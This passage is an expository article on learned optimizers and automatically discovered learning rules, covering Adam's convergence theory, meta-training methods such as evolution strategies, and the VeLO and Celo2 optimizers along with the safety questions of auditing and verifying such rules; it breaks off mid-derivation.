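# Safety of Learned Optimizers and Automatically Discovered Learning Rules

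## What a learning rule is and how one can be discovered

A learning rule is a procedure that uses data and a model's current state to change what the model does. Neural networks, which underlie most current artificial intelligence, get their abilities from such rules. For decades people wrote the rules by hand, starting from a mathematical argument or a guess about how brains work, and then spent years finding out how the rules behaved. Computers can now produce rules too, either by tuning one with a second training process or by using a search program to assemble one from pieces of code. Both methods keep the rules that produce models that perform well. This selection doesn't require anyone to understand a rule, so its users have to find out afterwards where it works and what it does to the models it trains.

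### Gradient descent and Adam

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it requires a score, called the loss, that measures how badly it does on some data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly.

An optimizer is a learning rule that turns gradients into changes of a network's weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

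θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η g(t)

Here θ stands for the weights, g(t) for the gradient at θ(t−1), and η for the step size, or learning rate, which the user picks. Going through a large dataset at every step would take too much compute, so practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Each step then takes little compute but is noisy.

Most large networks train with Adam, a rule that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). It keeps two running averages for every weight:

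m(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

It then corrects both averages and takes the step:

m̂(t) = m(t) / (1 − β₁^t) and v̂(t) = v(t) / (1 − β₂^t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε)

The average m smooths out noise between batches. The average v tracks the squared size of the gradient, and dividing m by the square root of v gives weights with large and small gradients steps of similar size. Both averages start at zero and are too small early on, so the corrections marked with hats scale them up. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a step size of 0.001.

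On Adam's first step, the average m equals 0.1g, and the correction turns it back into g. In the same way, v̂ becomes g². The ratio is then g divided by its absolute value, so each weight moves by almost exactly η, however large or small its gradient. Multiplying the loss by a thousand makes gradient descent's steps a thousand times as long but hardly changes Adam's. According to Kingma and Ba, later steps also rarely exceed η by much. The main exception is when a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and suddenly becomes nonzero.

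### What a guarantee looks like

Hand-designed rules often come with theorems, at least for simple problems. Take a single weight x and the loss f(x) = λx²/2, where λ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is λx, so gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλx(t) = (1 − ηλ) x(t)

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum, at zero, by the same factor. The distance shrinks exactly when that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means when η lies between 0 and 2/λ. With λ = 10 the limit is 0.2. A step size of 0.05 gives the factor 0.5, and a step size of 0.25 gives −1.5:

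| Step | x with η = 0.05 | x with η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −3.375 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

With many weights, the same calculation holds separately along each principal direction of a quadratic loss, so the most sharply curved direction limits the step size for all of them. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09 and diverges with 0.11, although 0.11 would be safe along the direction with curvature 1.

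The guarantee is complete for quadratic losses, but the loss of a neural network is not quadratic. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on full datasets and tracked the largest curvature of the loss. It rose to about 2/η, where the quadratic theory predicts that instability begins, and then stayed near that value. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. The theory correctly predicted where instability would begin, but not that training would still make progress after that point.

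The mismatch is worse for language models. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared real training runs of models with up to 787 million weights to local quadratic approximations of the same runs. They always found directions of negative curvature. A negative λ makes the factor 1 − ηλ larger than 1 for every positive η, so the approximation predicts that training will diverge at any step size, but the real runs stayed stable.

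Kingma and Ba published a mistaken proof that Adam's average regret goes to zero on convex (bowl-shaped) problems. Regret is the gap between the optimizer's total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Reddi, Kale and Kumar built the first counterexamples in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), and Heilman and Mohanty found one for every setting of β₁ and β₂ in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026).

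Their example uses one weight x, confined between −1 and 1, and losses that are straight lines. The slopes repeat in the cycle 2 + δ, −1, −1, where δ is a small positive number. The slopes in each cycle add up to δ, so the best value of x is −1. But Adam divides by the size of the gradient. In the extreme case with no memory (both β values and ε are zero), every step has the same length whatever the slope, so each cycle takes one step left and two steps right. The weight drifts to 1, the worst point, and stays there. Heilman and Mohanty prove that the drift persists for any amount of memory, provided δ is small enough.

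Adam trains most of the world's large models despite the counterexamples to its convergence. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the counterexamples pick a problem after Adam's settings are fixed, whereas practitioners tune the settings to a problem they already have. For a fixed class of smooth problems with a limit on how widely gradients vary between batches, the paper proves that Adam approaches points where the gradient vanishes, or at least a neighborhood of such points, if β₁ stays below √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on the problem and rises as batches get smaller. The counterexamples remain valid, since they address the case where the settings are chosen first. Reaching this understanding took more than a decade, even though Adam is only a few lines long and its designers understood every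 term, and a rule newly found by automated search has had no such analysis.

### Two loops

Discovering a learning rule takes two nested processes. The inner loop is the ordinary training of one model by a given rule. The outer loop, also known as meta-training, changes or selects the rule itself according to how well inner loops turn out. The score that the outer loop improves is the meta-objective. For an optimizer with adjustable parameters φ, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, write the goal as

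minimize over φ the average, across tasks, of (1/T) Σ L(θ(t))

where L is the loss of the model in training and the sum runs over T inner-loop steps. Researchers call such a stretch of steps an unroll. Some of them score only the final loss, which puts no price on a high loss along the way.

Meta-generalization is how well a rule works on tasks, model sizes and run lengths that the outer loop never used. *The Evolution of Learning* (1990) describes an early experiment small enough to show all of these parts. In it, David Chalmers evolved rules for single-layer networks. Each rule was a formula that calculated the change in a weight from four quantities present at that connection: the input a, the output o, the desired output t and the weight w. Ten coefficients and an overall scale, coded in 35 bits, determined the formula.

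In the inner loop, a network with random weights went through its training examples ten times. The meta-objective was average accuracy over 20 tasks. For the outer loop Chalmers used a genetic algorithm, which copied the better of 40 bit strings more often, recombined them and flipped occasional bits, for 1,000 generations. The initial rules learned nothing. One run ended at

Δw = 4a(t − o)

which is the delta rule, a standard hand-designed method. It scored 98.0%. Another run ended at 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) and scored 98.3%. The scores barely separate the two rules, but the formulas do. When an input is off (a = 0), the delta rule leaves its weight alone, and the second rule pushes the weight the opposite way from the one it would take with the input on.

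Chalmers also held out ten tasks. Rules evolved on 20 tasks averaged 92.3% on those tasks and 91.9% on the held-out ones. When the outer loop used only one task, the winning rules averaged 89.7% on it and 53% on other tasks, where guessing gives 50%. The meta-objective was therefore nearly as high for rules that failed on other tasks as for rules that generalized. Evolving rules on about ten tasks was enough to close the gap, but the networks were tiny, and Chalmers had chosen a space of formulas that he knew contained the delta rule.

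### Where a discovered rule can live

Chalmers's rule was a short list of coefficients. The rules that researchers study now take one of three forms. Some are stored in the weights of a second network, which takes in gradients and outputs changes to the first network's weights. This second network is called a learned optimizer, and in Celo2 it is very small, with two hidden layers of eight units each. Other rules are program code that an outer loop has written, altered and selected. A rule can also be encoded in a model's activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its prompt. This happens in in-context learning, where a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. An examiner therefore has to work from a table of numbers, readable text, or a pattern that exists only while the model runs.

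Attempts to automate the discovery of learning rules date back to at least 1987. In his diploma thesis that year, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that no small number of algorithms could capture the essence of learning. By his own account in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), the thesis applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to itself in order to evolve better ways of evolving programs, and then added further levels of the same kind. He later designed a network that could observe and change its own weights, which he described in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, and from 1994 he worked on decision-making systems that modify the way they modify themselves. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried a more modest approach. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* treats the rule as a function with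 adjustable parameters, shared by many neurons, and fits those parameters by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) searched over program code instead. In *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (1995), they studied, in theory and experiment, how well a rule fitted on one set of tasks performs on another, which is now called meta-generalization.

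### Why the training rule matters for safety

Many models can share one training rule. Heilman and Mohanty list four language models from different developers (BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3), all trained with Adam or its close variant AdamW. Any effect the rule has on a finished model is therefore present in all four.

There is good evidence that rules leave such marks. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through training, from 2/200 to 2/300, the network's curvature immediately began climbing toward the new limit of 300. The larger step size had been holding it down. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and a rule's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of them over others. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) cites several studies of simple networks in which a larger step size, still within the stable range, changes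 that bias. It is much less clear whether these marks affect anything people care about. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether sharply curved solutions differ from others in any important way.

A discovered rule could give every model it trains a tendency that nobody chose. Comparing those models with one another would not reveal the tendency, because they would all share it.

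Four questions therefore apply to any discovered rule, and answering one seldom settles the others. The first is whether the rule generalizes beyond the tasks of its outer loop. Held-out tasks like Chalmers's can measure this to the extent that they resemble the eventual use. The second is how the rule fails. Divergence, as with η = 0.25 above, is easy to notice. Adam's failure on the repeating slopes is more troubling because the weight settles at the worst point and appears to have converged.

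Two questions about a learning rule are whether it can be audited and whether it can be verified. An audit aims to explain what a rule does and why, as when Chalmers recognized the delta rule in a string of evolved coefficients. Verification establishes, by proof or by a statistical bound, that a rule has a stated property on a stated class of problems. The condition on η verifies gradient descent for quadratics, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues verifies Adam for their class of smooth problems.

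People can understand a rule without having verified it. Kingma and Ba could explain the purpose of every term in Adam, but their convergence proof was wrong. A proof can also leave out what matters most. Proving that a rule drives the loss to its minimum does not establish which of many minima it reaches, or whether the resulting model is a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective.

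## Learned optimizers: a network trained to update other networks

A learned optimizer uses a small neural network to update a model's weights, whereas Adam applies one short formula to every weight. The network's own weights, φ, come from meta-training.

### The first design: an LSTM for every weight

The field in its present form began with Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory h from one step to the next, with two layers of 20 units. For each weight of the model in training, the LSTM takes in that weight's gradient and its memory from the previous step. It outputs the change to the weight and a new memory:

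θ(t+1) = θ(t) + u(t), where [u(t), h(t+1)] = LSTM(g(t), h(t); φ)

All copies of the LSTM share φ, but every weight has its own memory, so weights with different gradient histories get different updates. Sharing keeps φ small and lets one optimizer train models of any size. The memory can accumulate past gradients much as Adam's running averages do, except that meta-training determines what it stores. One shared LSTM was not enough for an image network with two types of layer, so Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each type.

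Their meta-objective was the sum of the losses at all steps of a run. Users mostly care about the final loss, but using only that would have given the optimizer no training signal from earlier parts of the run. They split each 100-step run into unrolls of 20 steps. To save computation, they also treated the model's gradients as independent of φ, even though φ affects the weights at which those gradients are computed.

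### From features to a weight change

Later designs mostly use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network without memory. Fixed formulas keep the running averages instead, as in Adam, and the MLP receives them as inputs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, list 39 inputs per weight for a standard version:

| Inputs for one weight | Number |
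|---|---|
| Current gradient and current value of the weight | 2 |
| Momentum: running averages of the gradient with decay rates 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 | 3 |
| Second moment: running average of the squared gradient, and its inverse square root | 2 |
| Momentum divided by the square root of the second moment | 3 |
| Average squared gradients over the weight's row and column in its matrix, and their inverse square roots | 12 |
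| Gradient and momentum rescaled by the row and column averages | 6 |
| Training progress: the step count on 11 different time scales | 11 |

Momentum divided by the square root of the second moment is Adam's step without its correction for early steps. An MLP that output one of those three inputs unchanged would therefore behave much like Adam.

The MLP outputs two numbers for each weight, a direction d and a magnitude m, and the optimizer subtracts

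Δθ = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m)

With d = 1 and m = 0, the weight moves by 0.001. The small constants keep meta-training stable by making the step insensitive to the raw outputs. For example, m would have to reach about 693 to double the step. The MLP has to be tiny because it runs once for every weight. Moudgil and colleagues describe a widely used version that has two hidden layers of four units each and 197 weights.

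### Why backpropagation through a training run fails

Meta-training requires computing how a change in φ would affect the inner loop. The direct way is to use backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. This treats a whole unroll as one long calculation and works back from the final loss through every update.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked this out for a very simple case, in which the optimizer is gradient descent and only its step size η needs learning. After T steps,

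dL/dη = −g(T) · Σ [(I − ηH(T−1)) ⋯ (I − ηH(i+1))] g(i)

where the sum runs over steps i = 0 to T−1, g(i) is the gradient at step i, H(i) is the matrix of curvatures there, and I is the identity matrix. Each term follows the effect of one update through all the later ones, and every later step multiplies it by another factor I − ηH. The earliest update picks up T − 1 such factors, so its term can grow or shrink exponentially with the length of the run.

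For the one-weight loss λx²/2 from the previous section, starting at x = 1, the formula reduces to −λ²T(1 − ηλ)^(2T−1). With λ = 10 and ten steps, a step size of 0.05 gives about −0.002, and a step size of 0.25 gives about 2.2 million. After ten more steps, the value for the larger step size grows to roughly 15 billion.

That second run diverges, but gradients can explode in successful runs too. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature in language models, which also makes the factors larger than 1. Metz and colleagues saw exponential growth in a variety of settings.

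Even an exact gradient can be useless. Metz and colleagues ran gradient descent with momentum on the loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w², starting from w = −1.2. With little momentum, the weight settles in the shallow minimum at 0. Slightly more momentum carries it into the deeper minimum near 3.5, and still more makes it swing between the two before settling in one of them. The final loss therefore has near-vertical jumps as momentum varies, and its slope at one setting gives the outer loop little information about where a better setting lies. The jumps get sharper as runs get longer. Small networks trained with Adam were just as sensitive. With all randomness fixed, varying the step size only between 0.1469 and 0.1484 produced drastically different models within 40 steps.

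Short unrolls avoid the long products but introduce a bias. In another experiment, Metz and colleagues learned Adam's step size for a small digit classifier over runs of 10,000 steps, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. With very short unrolls, the outer loop lowered the step size and made training worse. The sum of the short-unroll gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient. Unrolls of 1,000 steps or more moved the step size in the right direction. A short unroll measures only the immediate effect of an update, and the step size that looks best over the next few steps can be poor over thousands.

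### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the gradient without differentiating through the run at all. The outer loop adds random noise to φ, trains a model with the altered optimizer, and compares the scores. With n pairs of runs the estimate is

ĝ = 1/(2nσ²) · Σ ε(i) [L(φ + ε(i)) − L(φ − ε(i))]

where L is now the meta-objective and ε(i) is a random vector whose entries have variance σ². If adding ε(i) gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the bracket is positive and pushes the estimate along ε(i). The outer loop then moves φ the other way.

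Suppose φ is a single number and L(φ) = φ², so the true gradient at φ = 3 is 6. With σ = 0.1 and a draw of ε = 0.1, the two scores are 9.61 and 8.41, and the estimate is 0.1 × 1.2 / 0.02 = 6. Other draws would give different estimates, but the average over all draws is exactly 6. Pairing greatly reduces the noise. Without it, the same draw would give an estimate of 96.1 and the opposite draw would give −84.1, which also average to 6.

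For a less regular L, ES estimates the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average of L over a distribution of values around φ. Averaging smooths out the jumps that make backpropagation fail. In the experiments of Metz and colleagues, the variance of a backpropagation-based estimate of the same smoothed gradient started about five orders of magnitude below that of ES and ended about twenty orders above it, while the variance of ES stayed constant. ES also needs no record of the intermediate steps, and separate machines can run separate pairs. However, it requires a lot of computation, because every pair takes two complete training runs and the whole batch yields only one update of φ.

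Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update φ during a run without the bias of short unrolls. Plain ES on short unrolls draws new noise for each stretch of K steps and starts every noisy copy from the same inner model. The estimate then captures only what the noise does within K steps. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) let each copy keep its own inner model from one stretch to the next, and multiply its loss by all the noise it has received so far:

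ĝ(k) = 1/(2nσ²) · Σ ξ(i,k) [L⁺(i,k) − L⁻(i,k)], with ξ(i,k) = ε(i,1) + … + ε(i,k)

L⁺(i,k) is the loss over stretch k for the copy with noise added, and L⁻(i,k) is the loss for its partner, with the same noise subtracted. The noise in stretches 1 and 2 shaped the model with which stretch 3 began, so it partly determines the loss in stretch 3. Multiplying by the accumulated sum of the noise accounts for this effect. Noise from later stretches cannot have affected the loss, so the formula leaves it out.

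Vicol and colleagues prove that these estimates, added up over a run, average to the gradient of a smoothed objective, and to the exact gradient when the loss is quadratic. The proof assumes φ stays fixed throughout the run. In practice, meta-training changes φ after every stretch, so each inner model was trained partly by older versions of φ, and they recommend small outer steps to limit the resulting error. Accumulated noise can also increase the variance of the estimate. On a small language task, the variance first fell as they cut the run into more stretches, then rose in proportion to the number of stretches. They also meta-trained an optimizer on 1,000-step runs in stretches of only four steps. PES reached lower losses than plain ES on the same stretches, and its results varied less between starting values of φ.

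### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to meta-train one optimizer for general use, with Google's computing power behind it. In their experiments a tiny MLP did not have enough capacity for many different tasks, but a bigger one would have been too slow to run for every weight. They solved this with two levels. For each weight matrix, an LSTM with 512 units runs once per step. Its inputs include the fraction of training completed, statistics of the gradients, and whether the loss is falling or rising over several time scales. The LSTM outputs the weights of an MLP, which it forms by mixing a bank of weight sets that meta-training has fitted. That MLP, with two hidden layers of four units, then computes the change to each weight in the matrix:

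Δp = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · c) · ‖p‖

Here d comes from the MLP, c is a step-size signal from the LSTM, and ‖p‖ is the size of the weights p. Two layers of one model can therefore follow different update formulas, and both formulas can change during training.

VeLO users don't have to tune a step size, but they must specify the number of training steps in advance, a caveat that *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) stresses. VeLO's updates are also slow, taking about 46 times as long per weight as those of plain gradient descent on Google's chips. Metz and colleagues estimated that this would add only about 2% to the training time of a model with 540 billion weights, because other calculations take up most of that time.

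VeLO's meta-objective was the training loss at the end of the run. This produced lower final losses than using the average loss over the run, but VeLO sometimes lets the loss plateau or rise for part of a run. The team had to complete each run to score it, so they used ES on full-length runs. A generator produced the tasks, which included image classifiers, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data), small language models and other learned optimizers. It also added random complications, such as lower numerical precision or gradients that arrive several steps late.

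Losses on such different tasks have no common scale, so Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length 1 before averaging. They found that this worked well in practice but acknowledged that it left them without a well-defined meta-objective. There is therefore no single function that VeLO's meta-training minimized.

Meta-training VeLO took about four weeks on up to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips), or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The team intervened throughout. After 17 days on the smallest tasks, they switched to larger ones because the optimizer was overfitting. When evaluation runs began to diverge, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and doubled the batch size. Because VeLO performed poorly on long runs, they later raised the maximum run length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. They called the process "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". They could do only one run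 at full scale, so nobody can tell how different VeLO would have been if they had intervened at other times.

### Celo2, line by line

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues released in February 2026, takes the opposite approach and asks much less of the learned part. At each training step it does the following for every weight matrix p:

1. Update the running averages of the gradient and its square.
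2. Assemble the input features and divide each one by its root mean square (its typical size) across the matrix.
3. Run the MLP to get one number per weight. Together these numbers form a proposed update Δp.
4. Orthogonalize Δp.
5. Divide Δp by its root mean square.
6. Set p to p − ηΔp − ηαp, where the user chooses the step size η and the weight decay α, which shrinks the weights slightly.

The MLP gets no training-progress features and no longer outputs a magnitude. The user supplies the step size, usually with a schedule that raises it briefly and then lowers it to zero.

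Step 4 needs some explanation. A matrix stretches its input strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Orthogonalization keeps the directions and makes the amounts of stretching nearly equal. Celo2 does this with the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication. It scales the update down and then applies

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

five times. Each amount of stretching s goes through the same formula, becoming 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Two directions that start at 0.9 and 0.1 end at about 0.68 and 0.71, so a ninefold difference nearly disappears.

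Step 5 then normalizes every update to the same typical size, and η scales that size. With η = 0.0002, the value Moudgil and colleagues used for a language model with 124 million weights, the root-mean-square change from the learned update is 0.0002 per step, whatever the MLP outputs. The MLP therefore cannot produce a huge step, and it has almost no control over the update's relative strength in different directions. But it still determines the directions, and poor directions at every step could also ruin a model.

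Celo2's wrapper around the MLP is similar to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that orthogonalizes the momentum instead of an MLP's output. Moudgil and colleagues made the two optimizers identical in every other respect and trained the same 124-million-weight model with each. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but replacing momentum with a learned update barely changed the final loss on this task (3.3559 and 3.3564).

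Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU, compared with about three million chip-hours for VeLO. It used four image-classification tasks, covering digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers, with all images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The outer loop used PES to minimize the average loss on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, split into stretches of 50 steps.

An addition called task augmentation made the tasks more varied. The outer loop multiplies a model's starting weights by a random factor c, typically between 0.001 and 1,000, and the model divides them by c before using them. The model computes the same function, but its gradients are c times smaller and its weights have to move c times as far, so an update formula suited to only one scale will score badly.

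### What the designer still decides

Moudgil and colleagues measured how much several of their choices mattered. They used a simpler variant of Celo2 without orthogonalization, meta-trained it again after each change, and used the result to train a language model with 30 million weights:

| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 3.812 |
| 32 units per hidden layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |
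| Magnitude output restored | 3.900 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| 4 units per hidden layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Removing task augmentation hurt performance most, although augmentation changes only the tasks, not the optimizer's design. Bigger networks did not help. Adding output normalization only after meta-training gave 3.992, slightly worse than leaving it out, so the MLP has to be meta-trained with the normalization in place.

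The experiment also shows how information can enter an optimizer without passing through the outer loop. Celo2 was meta-trained only on tiny images, but its designers chose features and sizes that did well on a language model. In effect, they ran a third loop by hand around the other two. Training a larger language model is therefore not an entirely new kind of task for Celo2, because its design was chosen using a language model, even though its MLP was never meta-trained on one.

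Huang and colleagues made a similar choice in a newer meta-training method for optimizers of this type. They observed that when every unroll starts from a fresh model, only the long ones reach the late steps of training, so the optimizer gets too little meta-training on those steps. Their method saves the inner model at the point of an unroll where its loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed, and starts many later unrolls from there. Restarting 10% of the time worked best on a small image task, but higher rates did better on a 124-million-weight language model, where they settled on 80%.

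The frequent restarts made meta-training unstable because an optimizer with little training repeatedly had to handle the hardest part of the run. Huang and colleagues therefore began by scoring the optimizer on how closely its updates matched those of a hand-designed one, with a weight of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on size. They then gradually shifted the score to the task loss. With this method, the designer must also choose which existing optimizer the new one imitates at first. Muon worked best for Celo2, and AdamW worked best for an MLP without orthogonalization. Meta-training Celo2 this way took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one GPU, compared with 5 hours and 11 minutes for the original recipe on the same hardware.

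In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) restrict the learned part differently, by letting it only combine past gradients. Their optimizer divides a model's weights into groups of at most 256 and stores averages of each group's past gradients over separate periods, for example the latest step, the two before it and the four before those. For each group, a network with 37,389 weights outputs one coefficient per stored average. The update is the negative of the sum of the averages, each multiplied by its coefficient. The network is far larger than Celo2's MLP but has less freedom over individual weights, because it can move a group only in directions that are combinations of that group's past gradients. An MLP that runs separately on each weight can also move the group in other directions.

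Choi and colleagues also changed the meta-objective to the relative change in loss on held-out data, summed over the steps of an unroll. An optimizer therefore doesn't score better by fitting the training examples in a way that fails to generalize. VeLO's meta-objective is final training loss and Celo2's is average training loss, so neither uses held-out data. All three objectives measure only loss, so any other property of the trained model can vary without affecting the score.

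## How learned optimizers behave outside their training tasks

The use of a learned optimizer can differ from its meta-training in three ways: the task can be new, such as text instead of images, the model can be larger, or the training run can be longer than any unroll in the outer loop. Real use usually combines all three, because meta-training on large models takes too much compute.

### What broke the earlier optimizers

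The LSTM optimizer of 2016 worked on larger networks and longer runs than it was trained on, but not with a different activation function, the fixed formula that each unit applies to its input. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained it on 100-step runs of a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 20 units. It still beat tuned hand-designed optimizers when they doubled the width, added a second hidden layer or continued to 200 steps. The original classifier used the sigmoid function, which maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, the optimizer no longer worked well. The images and the number of weights had not changed, so similarity in size and data was not enough for the optimizer to work well on the new task.

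More varied meta-training helped. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks and then varied one property of a task at a time. The optimizer matched Adam with the best of eight step sizes, even at some network widths and batch sizes outside the meta-training range. It diverged on a classifier of small photographs, which was further from the meta-training tasks. Although none of those tasks involved training an optimizer, it could train a new learned optimizer from scratch about as well as Adam could for 10,000 outer-loop steps, after which the new optimizer got worse.

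VeLO had far more meta-training, but Moudgil and colleagues report that it fails to generalize to models with more than about 600 million weights. Its problems were not limited to large models. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Fady Rezk and colleagues ran it on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark, against five hand-designed optimizers with default settings. These are the training losses after a fixed number of steps:

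| Task | VeLO | Best hand-designed optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1229 | 0.1220 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on molecular data, even though the comparison favored it because its competitors were untuned. On ImageNet, however, it had the lowest loss on held-out images despite its high training loss. An optimizer's rank can therefore depend on whether a test uses training loss or held-out loss.

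Rezk and colleagues also varied VeLO's one setting, the run length that users must specify in advance. They used either the number of steps that would fill the benchmark's time limit or 75% of that number. VeLO reached the training target on the advertisement task only with the shorter run length and on the molecule task only with the longer one, so the setting needed tuning in practice.

### The results of 2026

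Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on tiny image classifiers, using at most 2,000 steps. They then used it to train GPT-3 XL, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than those classifiers. Training was stable, and Celo2 outperformed both AdamW and VeLO.

Moudgil and colleagues still tuned the step size and weight decay for Celo2, as they did for AdamW. Celo2's chosen step size was 0.000464 for a model with 30 million weights, 0.0002 for 124 million and 0.00002 for 1.3 billion. AdamW needed an even larger reduction, from about 0.02 to 0.0002. The results therefore show that Celo2's update direction carries over to much larger models, but not that Celo2 can choose its own step size. The researchers also used Adam to train the embeddings, the tables that turn pieces of text into numbers. The largest run used half as much text per weight as the smaller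 ones and had no comparison with Muon.

In a test of longer runs, Celo2 trained a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. That is 25 times the longest unroll in its meta-training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps and also beat tuned AdamW. VeLO's meta-training was more relevant to this task, since it included vision transformers, ImageNet data and much longer runs.

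Atari games were a harder test of generalization because in reinforcement learning a model learns from the results of its own actions, so its data change as it improves and its gradients are very noisy. On three games, Celo2 performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on large models.

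Huang and colleagues applied their meta-training method, ELO, both to Celo2 and to a plain MLP optimizer without orthogonalization. They trained two image models on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the usual validation images and on ImageNet-V2, a separately collected set:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 on V2 | Vision transformer | Vision transformer on V2 |
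|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 63.39 | 74.03 | 61.30 |
| Plain MLP | 65.31 | 53.51 | 32.10 | 25.69 |
| Plain MLP with ELO | 74.08 | 62.10 | 75.15 | 62.08 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 63.39 | 75.86 | 62.76 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 64.03 | 76.42 | 63.89 |

ELO raised the plain MLP's accuracy on the vision transformer from 32% to 75% with the same architecture and four tiny meta-training tasks. Much of the earlier failure on long runs therefore came from the meta-training method. This comparison does not include Muon.

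Celo2 with ELO had a lower loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. The largest model is a fairer test of generalization because Huang and colleagues used the two smaller ones to choose ELO's settings. They acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

Choi and colleagues tested the longest extrapolation relative to meta-training, using an optimizer that recombines past gradients. They meta-trained it on 160-step runs of networks with fewer than 10,000 weights, then ran it for 100,000 steps on a small version of the language model BERT. The final validation loss was 3.463, against 3.810 with Adam. On a small GPT model trained for 50,000 steps, the margin was narrow (4.250 against 4.268).

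These wins depended on Adam training the embeddings and the output layer. When the learned optimizer trained every weight, its loss was higher than Adam's on both models, at 3.889 against 3.815 on BERT and 4.299 against 4.268 on GPT. The BERT win also depended on a long gradient history. When Choi and colleagues limited the history to 63 steps, the loss rose to 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The experiment is good evidence that a learned rule can stay stable for 625 times its meta-training length. Because both models had only two layers and Adam ran with default settings, it is weak evidence that the rule beats a well-tuned competitor.

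### Why a run diverges

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, explained divergence with a model simple enough to solve. The loss at step t is a noisy quadratic,

½ (θ − ξ(t))ᵀ H (θ − ξ(t))

where H is the matrix of curvatures and ξ(t) is a random shift of the minimum, which stands in for the differences between batches. The optimizer makes the update

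θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (αI + P) g(t)

Meta-training learns the matrix P. The number α is the step size of an ordinary gradient descent term, which the designer adds and the outer loop leaves alone. Since the gradient g(t) is H(θ(t) − ξ(t)), the weights follow

θ(t+1) = Aθ(t) + (I − A)ξ(t), with A = I − (αI + P)H

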